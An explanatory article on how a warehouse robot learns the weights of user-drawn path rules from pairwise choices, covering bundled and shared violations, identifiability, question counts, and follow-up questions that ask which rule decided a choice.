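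Dennler and colleagues compared this with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. It draws movements at random from one region of the possible movements, then shifts and narrows that region towards those the user ranked highly. The movements get better over time, but they can become so similar that people struggle to tell them apart. The researchers' own method, CMA-ES-IG, draws candidates from a region updated in the same way, then selects the most informative ones.

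They first tested all three on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four movements at a time over 30 rounds. *Alignment* measures how closely the software's estimate matched the user's true preferences, and *quality* measures how much the user liked the movements shown. Both are scored over the whole session, and the best possible score is 1.

| Method | Alignment, 8 features | Alignment, 32 features | Quality, 8 features | Quality, 32 features |
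|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

With eight features, information gain learned the user's preferences slightly better than the other methods, but the quality of the movements it showed stayed around zero. A user couldn't have told from the questions that the robot was learning. With 32 features, information gain learned less than the other methods, so a robot can show people better movements without learning less.

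Dennler and colleagues then tried the methods with real people, who taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small social robot called Blossom how to express happiness, sadness or anger. Participants found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than the earlier approaches on both robots. This is better evidence than the Waterloo comments because every participant tried the different methods and could compare them. But CMA-ES-IG both improves the movements and keeps them easy to tell apart, so we can't attribute users' preference for it to the improvement alone.

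The Waterloo method falls between these approaches. As long as the user answers consistently, the current best path for a given trip never gets worse, but a user who keeps rejecting shortcuts will keep being offered new ones. Each rejection narrows the possible weights, but the user sees only another path through areas they marked, often on a different trip from the last one. After several rejections in a row, they could easily think their answers are being ignored.

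## What a choice leaves out

The software uses every answer, but users have reason to doubt this because a rejection can leave the feasible set almost as large as before. The path cost formula explains why, and it also shows that some of what the user cares about cannot be learned from any choice between two paths.

### An example with four paths

The following example is invented. A user has drawn two rules that affect a trip. The minor rule is a speed limit in a quiet corridor, with a true weight of 5 seconds. The major rule keeps the robot out of a busy pedestrian area, with a true weight of 60 seconds. The robot doesn't know either weight. It can take four paths, and paths A and B here are different from those in the opening example.

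| Path | Travel time | Violations of the minor rule | Violations of the major rule | True path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 s | 0 | 0 | 100 s |
| A | 70 s | 1 | 1 | 135 s |
| B | 88 s | 1 | 0 | 93 s |
| C | 82 s | 0 | 1 | 142 s |

Path B is best for this user because it saves 12 seconds over path 0, and its violation bothers them only as much as 5 seconds of delay. But the software starts with path 0, which breaks no rules. The minimum-weight search then sets both weights to zero, which makes A look best, so the first question compares path 0 with A, and the user keeps path 0.

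In the model, this means that 100 ≤ 70 + w(minor) + w(major), or

w(minor) + w(major) ≥ 30.

The robot learns from the answer only that the weights satisfy the inequality. The true weights, 5 and 60, satisfy it, but so do 60 and 5, which would make C the best path, and 50 and 50, which would make path 0 the best.

Each weight has an upper limit of 100 seconds, the travel time of path 0, so the feasible set starts as a square with sides of 100. The answer cuts a triangle with 4.5% of the square's area off one corner. If the questions stopped here, the software would plan with the largest feasible weights and the robot would drive path 0. The user would have preferred B but has never seen it.

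### Several violations, one answer

The user rejected A because of the pedestrian area and would have tolerated the speeding. The software can't work this out because only the sum of the two weights appears in A's cost. We can call violations of several constraints by one path *bundled violations*, since the user has to accept or reject them together. Each choice produces a single inequality, however many constraints a path violates.

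When both paths break rules, each has its own bundle of violations. In the opening example, the choice gave 3·w(avoid) − 2·w(one-way) − w(slow) ≤ 6. This inequality alone doesn't put a fixed limit on any of the weights. The weight for the area to avoid can be at most 2 if the other two are zero, but it could be 50 if the weight for driving against the traffic is 72. The robot learns how one bundle compares with the other, but not how much the user minds either.

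Cui and Niekum point out in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* that two trajectories may each contain different bad sections, which makes them hard to compare as wholes. Their point is about making the comparison, but the inequality shows that the answer is also hard to interpret.

### Why accepting a bundle reveals more than rejecting it

If the user had accepted A, the software would have learned that w(minor) + w(major) ≤ 30. Neither weight can be negative, so each would have been at most 30.

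Rejecting it shows that at least one of the weights is 15 or more, since two smaller numbers couldn't add up to 30, but it doesn't show which one.

The difference grows with the size of the bundle. Suppose an alternative saves 30 seconds compared with a path that breaks no rules, and breaks each of several rules once. If every weight has an upper limit of 100 seconds, the two possible answers imply the following:

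| Rules broken | If the user accepts, every weight is at most | If the user rejects, some weight is at least | Share of the feasible set that a rejection removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 30 s | 30% |
| 2 | 30 s | 15 s | 4.5% |
| 3 | 30 s | 10 s | 0.45% |
| 5 | 30 s | 6 s | 0.002% |

The last column gives the fraction of the feasible set in which the weights add up to less than 30, which is 0.3ⁿ/n! for n rules. An acceptance would leave only this part of the set, while a rejection leaves the rest.

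A question about a large bundle therefore reveals much only if the user accepts. If all combinations of weights were equally likely, the last column would also be the probability that the user accepts, which would be very low. Real users seem to be more lenient, since participants in the Waterloo study accepted alternatives far more often than this. Starting with large bundles makes sense for a user who doesn't much mind violations, but a stricter user would put in the same effort to give answers that reveal very little.

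Accepting a path sets a fixed cap on the weights of the rules it breaks only if the rejected path has no violations that the accepted path avoids. Otherwise, the user may have accepted one violation to avoid another, and the cap rises with the weight of the violation they avoided. This problem becomes common once the user has given up the strict path, because the current best path then often breaks rules too.

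Rewards for using roads also weaken the asymmetry, because their weights are negative. Suppose an alternative saves 30 seconds, takes one step through an area to avoid, and follows a road the user likes for four steps. If the strict path doesn't use that road, accepting the alternative gives

w(avoid) + 4 · w(road) ≤ 30.

If the road's shortest step takes 2 seconds, the road's weight can be almost as low as −2. The area's weight could then be almost 38, since the user might have accepted the violation in order to use the road. Because the road's reward is limited in this way, a road can raise the cap by no more than the time the robot spends on it.

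The opposite can happen when the strict path follows the road and the alternative leaves it, because the lost reward acts like another violation in the bundle. A user who rejects the alternative may partly be objecting to the loss of the road, so the software can only conclude that the area's weight is above 22, rather than at least 30.

### Violations that both paths share

In the inequality, each constraint's weight is multiplied by φₖ(P) − φₖ(Q), the number of times path P breaks the constraint minus the number of times path Q does. If both paths break it equally often, this difference is zero, so the weight has no effect on the inequality.

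Suppose two paths both take five steps through the pedestrian area and the user picks the faster one. A user who doesn't care about the area would make the same choice as one who hates having the robot there. If one path took ten steps through the area and the other took eight, the answer would depend only on the two extra steps.

A shared violation can be useful because it leaves fewer weights in the inequality, so the software can draw a clearer conclusion about the others. It did this with the second question in the earlier example with two areas to avoid.

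If both paths in every pair share the same violation, the user's choices can't correct the weight the software gives it. This could happen if an area to avoid covers the only doorway to a destination, so that even the initial path has to cross it. The area's weight would then stay at its upper limit throughout the questions. Because the software plans the final routes with the largest feasible weights, the robot would take long detours around the area on other trips whenever it could, even if the user barely minds the robot crossing it.

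### Better doesn't mean good enough

A choice depends only on the difference between the two path costs, so a user who finds both paths fine and a user who finds both terrible can give the same answer.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the equivalent result for models that score written responses. Adding a constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences the same, so preferences alone can't determine the absolute level of the scores.

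The warehouse model has an advantage here because it measures everything in seconds. Given both weights in the four-path example, a robot could calculate that B has a cost of 93 seconds, but not whether the user finds that acceptable. One user might prefer to have an employee move the material if the best path has a cost above 90 seconds, which would rule out all four paths. Another might set the limit at 110 and accept B. If both users have the same weights, they will give the same answer to every pairwise query.

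Wilde and colleagues treat the current best path as approved, but the user has said only that it is better than the rejected paths.

Researchers who train language models have the same problem. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, write that a model trained on pairwise choices can rank responses but can't determine whether any of them is acceptable. They studied a common method in which a system generates several responses and returns the highest-scoring one. When they raised the number of candidates from 1 to 32, the system returned unacceptable responses more than twice as often.

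We shouldn't expect the same increase in a warehouse. A planner with the right weights can only find better paths by considering more of them, and it still couldn't tell whether the best path was good enough.

Whether either path is acceptable may not matter if the robot has to make the trip anyway. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who see everything relevant and choose according to the logistic model. With unlimited comparisons, their choices determine the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Acceptability matters when the robot could do something else, such as wait, ask for help or leave the job to a person. It also matters to a user who would redraw the map if they knew that every path was bad.

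Adding a constant to every *step* can change which path is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) analyses comparisons between short segments of equal length. If every step takes one second longer, both segments get worse by the same amount and the person's choice doesn't change. But a complete path of 30 steps gets ten seconds worse relative to one of 20. The Waterloo method avoids this problem by comparing complete paths, which can have different numbers of steps.

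Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. In the warehouse, comparing regrets wouldn't show whether either path is acceptable. Both paths have the same start and destination, so the regret of each is its cost minus the cost of the same best path, which cancels in the comparison. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree in this special case.

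### Faults that no rule covers

The path cost consists of travel time and the rules the user drew. It has no term for other objections, such as a path passing too close to a workbench or making an awkward series of turns. Users see the paths on a map and can take such things into account when choosing.

The software will explain the user's choice by the rules it has, even if the user had another reason. Suppose the major rule in the four-path example had a weight of only 10 seconds. The formula would then give A a total of 85 seconds, making it the best path. But A also passes a workbench, and the user would accept a 40-second delay to keep the robot away from it, though they never drew a rule for it. With those 40 seconds included, A's total is 125 seconds, so the user keeps path 0.

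The software again calculates that the two weights add up to at least 30, although they add up to 15. This removes the true weights from the feasible set, just as a mistaken answer would. A missing rule therefore causes errors in the weights of the rules the software does include.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes a diagram of how preference-learning systems learn, in which the true reward depends on features that the learner can't observe. The learner fits its own reward function to the choices that result from the true reward.

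Contradictory answers can be a sign that a rule is missing from the map. If the user rejects one path because of the workbench and accepts a similar violation elsewhere, the feasible set may become empty. But an ordinary mistake can also empty the set, so the software couldn't determine whether a rule was missing, let alone which one. The user would have to add the missing rule.

### Can later questions separate the weights?

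Later comparisons can't fill in everything a single choice leaves out. They can't show whether a path is acceptable, because the constant cancels in every comparison of two paths. They also can't identify an unnamed fault as long as the formula has no term for it. Whether they help with bundled and shared violations depends on which paths the map offers.

The reply is right if some paths break only one rule each. In the four-path example, B breaks only the minor rule and C breaks only the major one, so the software can test each rule by itself.

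According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a fairly small number of comparisons is enough in principle to predict preferences between all trajectories. But these comparisons also record how strongly the person prefers one trajectory, which a pairwise query doesn't. In practice, according to the same paper, we usually don't know whether the weighted sum is correct or which comparisons to use, so a learner needs considerably more of them.

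Even with the right paths, the map limits how precisely the software can measure a weight. Path B is 12 seconds faster than path 0, and path A is 12 seconds faster than path C. These are the only two pairs that differ in the minor rule alone, so the user's choice in either pair can only show whether that rule's weight is above or below 12. For the major rule, the corresponding pairs can only show whether its weight is above or below 18.

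Even if the user answered questions about all six possible pairs, the minor rule's weight could still be anything from 0 to 12, and the major rule's anything from 18 to 100, provided they add up to at least 30. No further question about this trip would reveal that the weights are 5 and 60. This doesn't affect the choice of path, because B is the best path for every remaining combination.

This is a question of *identifiability*. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers to every possible comparison contain enough information to find the true reward function or another that leads to the same best behaviour.

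Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two reward functions produce the same preferences between all trajectories, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. This is harmless if both lead to the same result in the intended application. The Waterloo software's stopping rule for a single trip relies on the same idea. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also first identifies which rewards are indistinguishable, then examines what can still be guaranteed.

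Uncertain outcomes make the ambiguity harder to ignore. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action worth nothing and a risky one with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who always answers consistently will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the risky action is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 10. The Waterloo model avoids this problem because the map doesn't change and the robot knows how long every path takes, but the problem would return if a shortcut were blocked half the time.

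The software also needs a way to relate the weights to each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that learned scores are only comparable between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. The warehouse model measures everything in seconds, and users weigh each rule against travel time. The software can therefore compare rules at opposite ends of the building, even if no path breaks both.

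### When the rules are always broken together

Sometimes the map makes it impossible to learn the weights of two rules separately. Suppose a corridor runs through an area to avoid and is also a one-way road against the robot's direction on its trip to the assembly line. On this trip, every step in the corridor breaks both rules. The two weights affect a path's cost only through their sum, so weights of 60 for the area and 5 for the one-way road give every path the same cost as weights of 5 and 60. The software can't tell which rule matters more, however many questions the user answers about this trip.

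It doesn't need to as long as the robot makes only this trip. But on the way back, the robot would drive with the traffic and break only the rule about the area. Suppose the shortcut saves 20 seconds on the return trip and takes one step through the area (ignoring any reward for using the road). If the area's weight is 60, taking the shortcut makes the user worse off by the equivalent of 40 seconds. If the weight is 5, avoiding the shortcut makes the user worse off by the equivalent of 15 seconds. Users with either weight would have given the same answers about the outward trip.

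Conservatively choosing the largest feasible weights would keep the robot out of the corridor in either case. This protects the first user from the more serious mistake but gives the second a detour they don't want.

The obvious solution is to ask about the return trip as well. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining data from several tasks reduced the ambiguity, and the 2020 Waterloo system combines answers across tasks. But that system limits both the number of questions and the tasks they cover, so the questions may never include the trip that would separate the two weights.

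The robot can therefore drive well on the trips the user has judged and still have the wrong weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that learning from human feedback can produce useful behaviour, but that the comparisons only partly determine the reward behind it. A warehouse manager shouldn't treat the estimated weights as a list of their priorities, or assume that the robot will handle a new loading dock as well as the old ones.

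## How many extra questions the missing information costs

The software can often make up for an ambiguous answer by asking another question. In the four-path example, it needs one or two more questions, depending on how it breaks a tie.

### The rest of the four-path example

After the user has kept path 0 and rejected path A, which breaks both rules, the software knows only that w(minor) + w(major) ≥ 30. The smallest total that the minimum-weight search can now find is 30, but any split of the 30 seconds between the two rules will do. Solvers for this kind of problem commonly return a corner of the feasible set, and two corners have a total of 30:

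| Estimate (minor, major) | Path 0 | Path A | Path B | Path C | Next alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 30) | 100 s | 100 s | 88 s | 112 s | B |
| (30, 0) | 100 s | 100 s | 118 s | 82 s | C |

With the estimate (0, 30), the software shows B beside path 0. The user accepts B, so w(minor) is at most 12 and, since the weights add up to 30, w(major) is at least 18. No other path beats B anywhere in the remaining feasible set. If the software treats ties as settled, it can stop after two questions.

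With the estimate (30, 0), the software shows C, which goes through the pedestrian area again. The user rejects it, so w(major) is at least 18. The software can no longer put all the weight on the minor rule, and it offers B in the third question. Once the user accepts B, the feasible set is the same as it would have been after two questions. The question about C was unnecessary because the other two answers already imply that w(major) is at least 18.

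Wilde and Kulić's algorithm requires only the smallest total, so the solver determines which corner is chosen. The choice could depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the software stores the rules. If the two corners are equally likely, the user answers 2.5 questions on average. In the unlucky case, the user has to look at every path.

C saves 18 seconds compared with path 0, while B saves only 12. The software prioritises large time savings, so when there are several tasks, a solver that picks the wrong corner also makes the software more likely to ask about this trip next.

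### How much information an answer can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit on how many questions richer answers could save. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and it halves the number of possibilities. A two-way choice provides at most one bit on average. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh) gives the same limit for pairwise comparisons of robot trajectories.

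The first question in the example falls well short of this. If all combinations of weights are equally likely, the user has a 95.5% chance of rejecting A, so that answer provides only about 0.07 bits. Accepting A would provide about 4.5 bits but is very unlikely, so the question provides 0.26 bits on average.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (*Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, 2018) asked users which of two simulated car journeys was better, then added a follow-up question about which of seven features was most responsible for the preference. There are 2 × 7 = 14 possible answers, so each can carry at most log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. Three of these answers can distinguish up to 2,744 possibilities, more than the 1,024 that ten plain choices can.

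The number of questions will probably fall by less than a factor of 3.8, because the limit assumes that all 14 answers are equally likely, and nobody will name a feature that is the same in both paths. Basu and colleagues note that their method tends to choose pairs that differ in very few features, because this makes the follow-up more useful. If a pair differs in only two features, the limit drops to two bits.

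In the warehouse, the user's choice and reason also overlap. A user who gives the pedestrian area as the reason must have chosen the path that avoids it, so the software can infer the choice from the reason. With seven rules, each broken by only one of the two paths, only seven of the 14 possible answers make sense, so an answer provides at most 2.8 bits.

Mistakes reduce the information further. If a user answers one in ten two-way questions incorrectly, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits. People can also misjudge or not know the reasons for their choice, in which case the follow-up question adds no information beyond the choice itself.

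Even a correct reason may not reduce the number of questions. Suppose the user rejects A and says that the major rule mattered more than the minor one. This rules out the estimate (30, 0) but not (15, 15), which also totals 30 and is now a corner of the feasible set. Under that estimate, path C would have a cost of 97 seconds, the lowest of any path, so the software could still show it next.

### Finding one decisive rule among eight

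The more rules a path breaks, the more questions could be avoided. Suppose a shortcut breaks eight rules and the user rejects it because of just one. They would accept a path that breaks any or all of the other seven.

If the planner could find a path for any subset of the eight rules, the software would need three questions. It would first show a path that breaks four of them. If the user rejects it, the decisive rule is one of those four; if the user accepts it, the rule is one of the others. The second question would narrow the four remaining rules to two, and the third would identify the decisive rule.

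Testing the rules one at a time takes up to seven questions, or about 4.4 on average if each rule is equally likely to be decisive. A user who can name the decisive rule needs to answer only one question.

The minimum-weight search is closer to testing one rule at a time. As in the four-path example, the smallest total weight that explains a rejection can fall entirely on one rule. The software then looks for a path that follows this rule but may well break the other seven. Whenever it picks the wrong rule, the user sees another path with the violation they objected to.

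The map may not have the paths that the three-question method needs. A similar problem in mathematics is group testing, where the goal is to find a few defective items by testing several together, as laboratories do when they pool blood samples. *Graph-Constrained Group Testing* (2010) formalizes the case where the items in each test must lie along a path through a network.

How much this restriction matters depends on the network. According to the survey *Group Testing* (2019), it adds few tests on networks where a random walk quickly spreads everywhere. But *Unconstraining graph-constrained group testing* (2018) gives the example of a balanced binary tree, a network that keeps splitting into two branches. Even with a single defective item, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of points, because about half the points are dead ends and a path that never repeats a point can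 reach at most two of them.

A warehouse with many cross-aisles is more like the first kind of network, and one with many dead-end aisles is more like the tree. The robot's paths are also more restricted than those in these studies, because every path for a given trip has the same start and destination.

Seven questions are still enough for the eight rules if the available paths can distinguish them and break no others, because the software can skip any question that wouldn't eliminate at least one rule. It may need more than seven if the only way around one of the eight rules breaks a ninth. A user who rejects that path might be objecting to breaking the ninth rule, so the software would have to ask about that too.

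### What the 2018 simulations found

The closest thing to a count of questions for the Waterloo method comes from Wilde and Kulić's simulations. They drew each artificial user's weights at random, up to a limit that they set as a share of the strict path's travel time. The table shows how many questions the minimum-weight search needed before it converged, meaning that it found no new path to propose:

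| Number of constraints | Weights up to 0.5% | Weights up to 5% | Weights up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The number of questions rises more slowly than the number of constraints. In a separate experiment with three hand-designed types of user, the method converged after five to eight questions.

In the worst case, the software would need as many questions as there are paths from start to destination. Even a ten-by-ten grid of blocks has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners. Several things can keep the number of questions below this limit. Many rules on a map don't affect a particular trip, so adding them creates no new alternatives. A single answer can also rule out many equivalence regions, and the software only proposes paths that could still be the best one.

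Some of these questions only confirmed what the software had already found. With ten constraints and the highest weights, the current best path was within 10% of the lowest possible cost after one question, but the software took 12 questions to converge. Wilde and Kulić explain that the strict path is often the best one for users with such high weights. These users have to reject one alternative after another because the software has no way to detect that it has already found their favourite. Over all the random trials, the final path was better than the strict path in 57.4%, and the questions brought no improvement in the rest.

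The artificial users never make mistakes or get tired. Real people would probably need more questions, particularly if the software has to allow for mistakes, as Wilde and colleagues acknowledge. The simulations also covered one trip at a time, unlike the 2020 study.

The simulations also didn't compare plain choices with richer answers, so we can't say how many of the 4 to 12 questions made up for information missing from earlier answers and how many the software would have needed anyway.

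### Do richer answers reduce the number of questions?

Wilde and colleagues suggest letting users say which feature decided their choice, since this could reduce the number of questions. They didn't test this, and they warn that it would make the interaction more complex.

More recent studies come closer but measure something slightly different. They usually give every method the same number of questions, as *CRED* does, and compare how well the robot has learned. Measuring how many questions a method saves would require running each method until it reached the same standard and then comparing the counts.

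Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot that has already learned from demonstrations and knows which features they left unclear. They test two ways of using this knowledge. The robot can start uncommitted about the unclear features, so that its questions focus on them, and it can tell the user which feature to concentrate on when comparing the paths.

Twelve participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks under every combination of the two methods. Both methods improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Telling participants what to focus on also reduced their workload. Changing the robot's starting assumptions led to better questions but had no effect on workload.

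In the study's simulations, the changed starting assumptions improved results over standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The benefit of directing attention didn't always last. When only one feature was unclear, performance with both methods peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot was learning about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

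These results are only indirect evidence about undesirable pairs. The robot names the feature, whereas the frustrated participants in the Waterloo study wanted to tell the robot which rule mattered. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers a wider range of answers, including descriptions of features, but simulates all of them. None of these studies counts the extra questions people answer because both paths are bad.

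### Counting minutes instead of questions

The number of questions doesn't fully measure the user's effort because richer questions can take longer to answer. If a method halves the number of questions but triples the time per answer, a warehouse manager spends 50% more time answering.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured this trade-off for software that learns to classify words as positive or negative. They timed people answering three kinds of question, then simulated how many answers the software would need to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the total answering time:

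| Question | Answers needed | Time per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 s | 95 min |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 s | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 s | 55 min |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but it takes slightly longer than picking one word. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' software therefore chooses questions by how many bits of information it expects to gain per second. This cut learning time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone.

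The same calculation applies to the warehouse, but these times don't, because judging words isn't much like judging paths on a map. Suppose each choice in the four-path example takes 20 seconds. The user answers 2.5 questions on average, which takes 50 seconds. A follow-up question that always spared them path C would reduce this to two choices, or 40 seconds. If the software asks the follow-up once, after the user rejects A, it saves time only if the user can answer it in under ten seconds. If it asks after both choices, each follow-up has to take less than five seconds.

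Neither Wilde and colleagues nor Basu and colleagues report how long participants spent on each choice, so we can't tell whether a follow-up question would save a warehouse user any time.

According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), psychologists have found that people answer faster when they have a stronger preference. In the four-path example, the wasted question is therefore probably quicker to answer than the useful one, because the costs of paths 0 and C differ by 42 seconds, while those of paths 0 and B differ by only seven.

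The software could also use the time the user takes to answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines this time with the choices to learn more from each comparison without asking the user anything else. If the user rejected A very quickly, the software could infer that the two weights add up to much more than 30, but not which rule was responsible.

Users may also have to wait for the next question. In the 2018 simulations with ten constraints and the highest weights, the software's searches for new weights add up to roughly six minutes over 12 questions. This matters only if the user stays at the screen throughout instead of answering between other tasks. Bıyık and colleagues describe methods that prepare several questions at once. The user waits less but has to answer more questions, because the software can't adapt each one to the previous answer.

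Software can take the burden on users into account when it decides whether to ask another question. The method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) subtracts a penalty for each question from the information it should provide, and stops when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. In the warehouse, this could spare strict users many of the questions that only confirm their first choice. Someone would still have to set the penalty, and the annoyance of seeing a second path through the pedestrian area may matter more to the user than the few seconds it takes to reject it.

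## Asking which constraint decided the choice

A user who rejects a path through the pedestrian area could tell the robot why. Users in the driving study by Basu and colleagues gave their reasons by answering a *feature query*, a follow-up question about which feature was most responsible for their preference. In the warehouse, the robot would ask which constraint decided the choice.

### How the robot learns from a reason

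Basu and colleagues give each feature a score, which is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two paths on that feature. Users tend to name the feature with the highest score but sometimes name another. With the warehouse's weights and violation counts, the formula becomes

Probability of naming rule k = exp(β · wₖ · |φₖ(P) − φₖ(Q)|) / Σⱼ exp(β · wⱼ · |φⱼ(P) − φⱼ(Q)|)

The sum covers every rule the user could name. If β is zero, the user names rules at random. The higher β is, the more reliably they name the rule with the highest score. Rewards for using roads have negative weights, so the software would have to ignore the minus sign.

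In the four-path example, path A breaks both rules once and path 0 breaks neither. Each rule's score is therefore its weight, which is 5 for the minor rule (the speed limit) and 60 for the major one (the pedestrian area). If β is 0.1, the user names the major rule 99.6% of the time.

The software updates its probabilities much as it does after a plain choice, but it multiplies the probability of each combination of weights by the probability of the user's reason as well as that of their choice. Suppose the robot considers only three combinations, all equally likely at first, and β is 0.1 for choices too. The user keeps path 0 and names the major rule:

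| Weights (minor, major) | Best path | After the choice | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) | B | 33% | 66% |
| (60, 5) | C | 33% | 0.3% |
| (50, 50) | 0 | 34% | 34% |

The choice hardly changes the probabilities of the three combinations, because all three predict it. But the user's reason for the choice almost rules out the combination under which the robot would drive through the pedestrian area.

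Multiplying the two probabilities treats the choice and the reason as independent once the weights are known. Basu and colleagues did this so that a user who picks the wrong path by mistake can still name the right feature. But the highest-scoring reason can then contradict the choice. If both weights were 20 seconds, the user would reject A because the two violations together outweigh the 30 seconds it saves. If travel time were one of the possible reasons, it would score highest, even though it favours A. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative that allows only reasons consistent with the choice, which would suit the warehouse better.

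### What the reason changes in the four-path example

If the user answers "The major rule decided it", the software learns only that w(major) ≥ w(minor) and can still show path C next. The answer halves the feasible set that remained after the choice, and C is the best path in only about 0.2% of what is left. But that 0.2% is in the corner with the smallest total weight, where the search starts. The user may therefore see another path through the pedestrian area straight after complaining about the first.

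A more specific answer would prevent this. Suppose the user says, "The major violation alone is not worth 30 seconds." This implies that w(major) ≥ 30, which leaves 70% of the original square feasible, compared with 48% after the first answer. But it rules out both A and C, since neither can be the best path if the major rule's weight is above 18. The smallest possible weights are now 0 for the minor rule and 30 for the major one, so the software shows B next. The user accepts it, and the software can stop after two choices.

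Few users would volunteer such an answer, so the software would have to ask, "Would you still reject path A if it kept to the speed limit?" The question describes a path that takes 70 seconds and breaks only the major rule, but the fastest real path that breaks only that rule, C, takes 82 seconds. The software can therefore learn something that no choice between real paths on this trip would reveal. But the user has to judge a path they can't see on the map.

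The more specific question also works for someone with weights of 20 and 20, who can say they would accept either violation alone but not both. If asked which rule decided the choice, they would have no good answer.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Basu and colleagues first simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights for seven driving features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The simulated users answered up to 40 questions, which the software selected from 7,000 prepared pairs. In one version they gave only their choices, and in the other they also gave reasons.

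With simulated users who never made mistakes, asking for reasons improved all four measures of learning. The software assigned higher probability to the true weights and to weights close to them, its best guess of the weights was more accurate, and the resulting driving was better. The statistical evidence was strongest for the probability of the true weights and weakest for the accuracy of the best guess.

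The advantage remained when the simulated users made mistakes. In a further test, the researchers varied how reliably users named the right feature, without telling the software how reliable they were. Even when the reasons were random, the software learned about as well as it did from choices alone. However, the users in this test always chose the better path, which real people wouldn't.

To make the simulated mistakes realistic, Basu and colleagues estimated β from the choices of a few real people. It was 5.65 when people were also asked for their reasons and 1.6 when they weren't. If people would choose correctly between two paths 80% of the time at 1.6, they would do so 99% of the time at 5.65.

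Having to give a reason may make people compare the paths more carefully. Participants in the later user study gave an average rating of 6.3 out of 7 when asked whether feature queries had improved their comparisons. But the version that asked for reasons also favoured pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare anyway. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing people the same pairs with and without the follow-up question.

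The simulations also tested an "I don't know" option, which simulated users chose to skip the feature query when all seven features were about equally likely to be the reason. For one set of true weights, the option raised the probability that the software gave, after 40 questions, to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to at least 0.8.

The researchers then had the software account for skipped answers when selecting questions, and the same probability dropped to 0.23. This was about as bad as never asking for reasons. Basu and colleagues hadn't expected a more accurate model of the user to make learning worse. They suspect the model works badly with their method of selecting questions, which maximises the share of candidate weights that each answer is expected to eliminate. A warehouse system could still offer the option, but its designers shouldn't assume that planning for skipped answers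 will help.

In the user study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each type. The software learned one reward function from each set of answers. Participants then compared the resulting driving in ten test situations and chose the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it more intelligent, effective and trustworthy.

This result doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. The version with feature queries collected 40 answers from each participant, counting choices and reasons separately, while the other collected 20. The pairs in the feature-query version may also have been easier to compare. Still, participants didn't seem to mind the extra work, and most found the feature queries useful.

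### Complaints the question can't capture

A user who dislikes both paths may want to complain about something the paths have in common. Suppose the software shows paths A and C, which both go through the pedestrian area. The user picks A because it is faster, but when asked for a reason, they name the pedestrian area because it bothers them in both paths.

Both paths break the major rule once, so its score is zero whatever its weight, and the user's answer can't raise the software's estimate of that weight. The answer instead lowers the estimate of the minor rule's weight, because users are most likely to name a feature that scores zero when the other scores are also low. The minor rule does have a low weight in this example, but the user wasn't talking about it.

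Users also need to understand the features. Basu and colleagues give this as a limitation because software increasingly learns its features from raw data, and these may be impossible to explain to a user. This is less of a problem in the warehouse because users drew the rules themselves, and the screen lists and highlights the rules each path breaks.

Even so, the list could leave out the real reason, such as a workbench that the user never drew a rule for. A user who rejected a path because of the workbench would have to skip the question or pick a wrong reason. The software could offer "another reason" as an answer. If the user picked it, the software would leave the weights unchanged and invite them to draw the missing rule.

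The follow-up question also makes the interaction more complex. Participants in the study by Wilde and colleagues drew 21 rules on average, which is far too many to go through after every choice. Listing only the rules that one path breaks more often than the other would shorten the list, but it would leave out rules that both paths break equally often, even if the user wanted to complain about one of them.

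### What users leave unsaid

If a user gives only one reason, the software could assume that nothing else mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with people choosing mushrooms. In the fullest version of the study, participants chose between two mushrooms, compared them on each feature separately, and described which features mattered.

If a participant mentioned only colour, the software created extra training pairs by swapping other features between the two mushrooms, on the assumption that the participant would still make the same choice. With five of the six features unmentioned, a single answer could produce up to 31 extra pairs.

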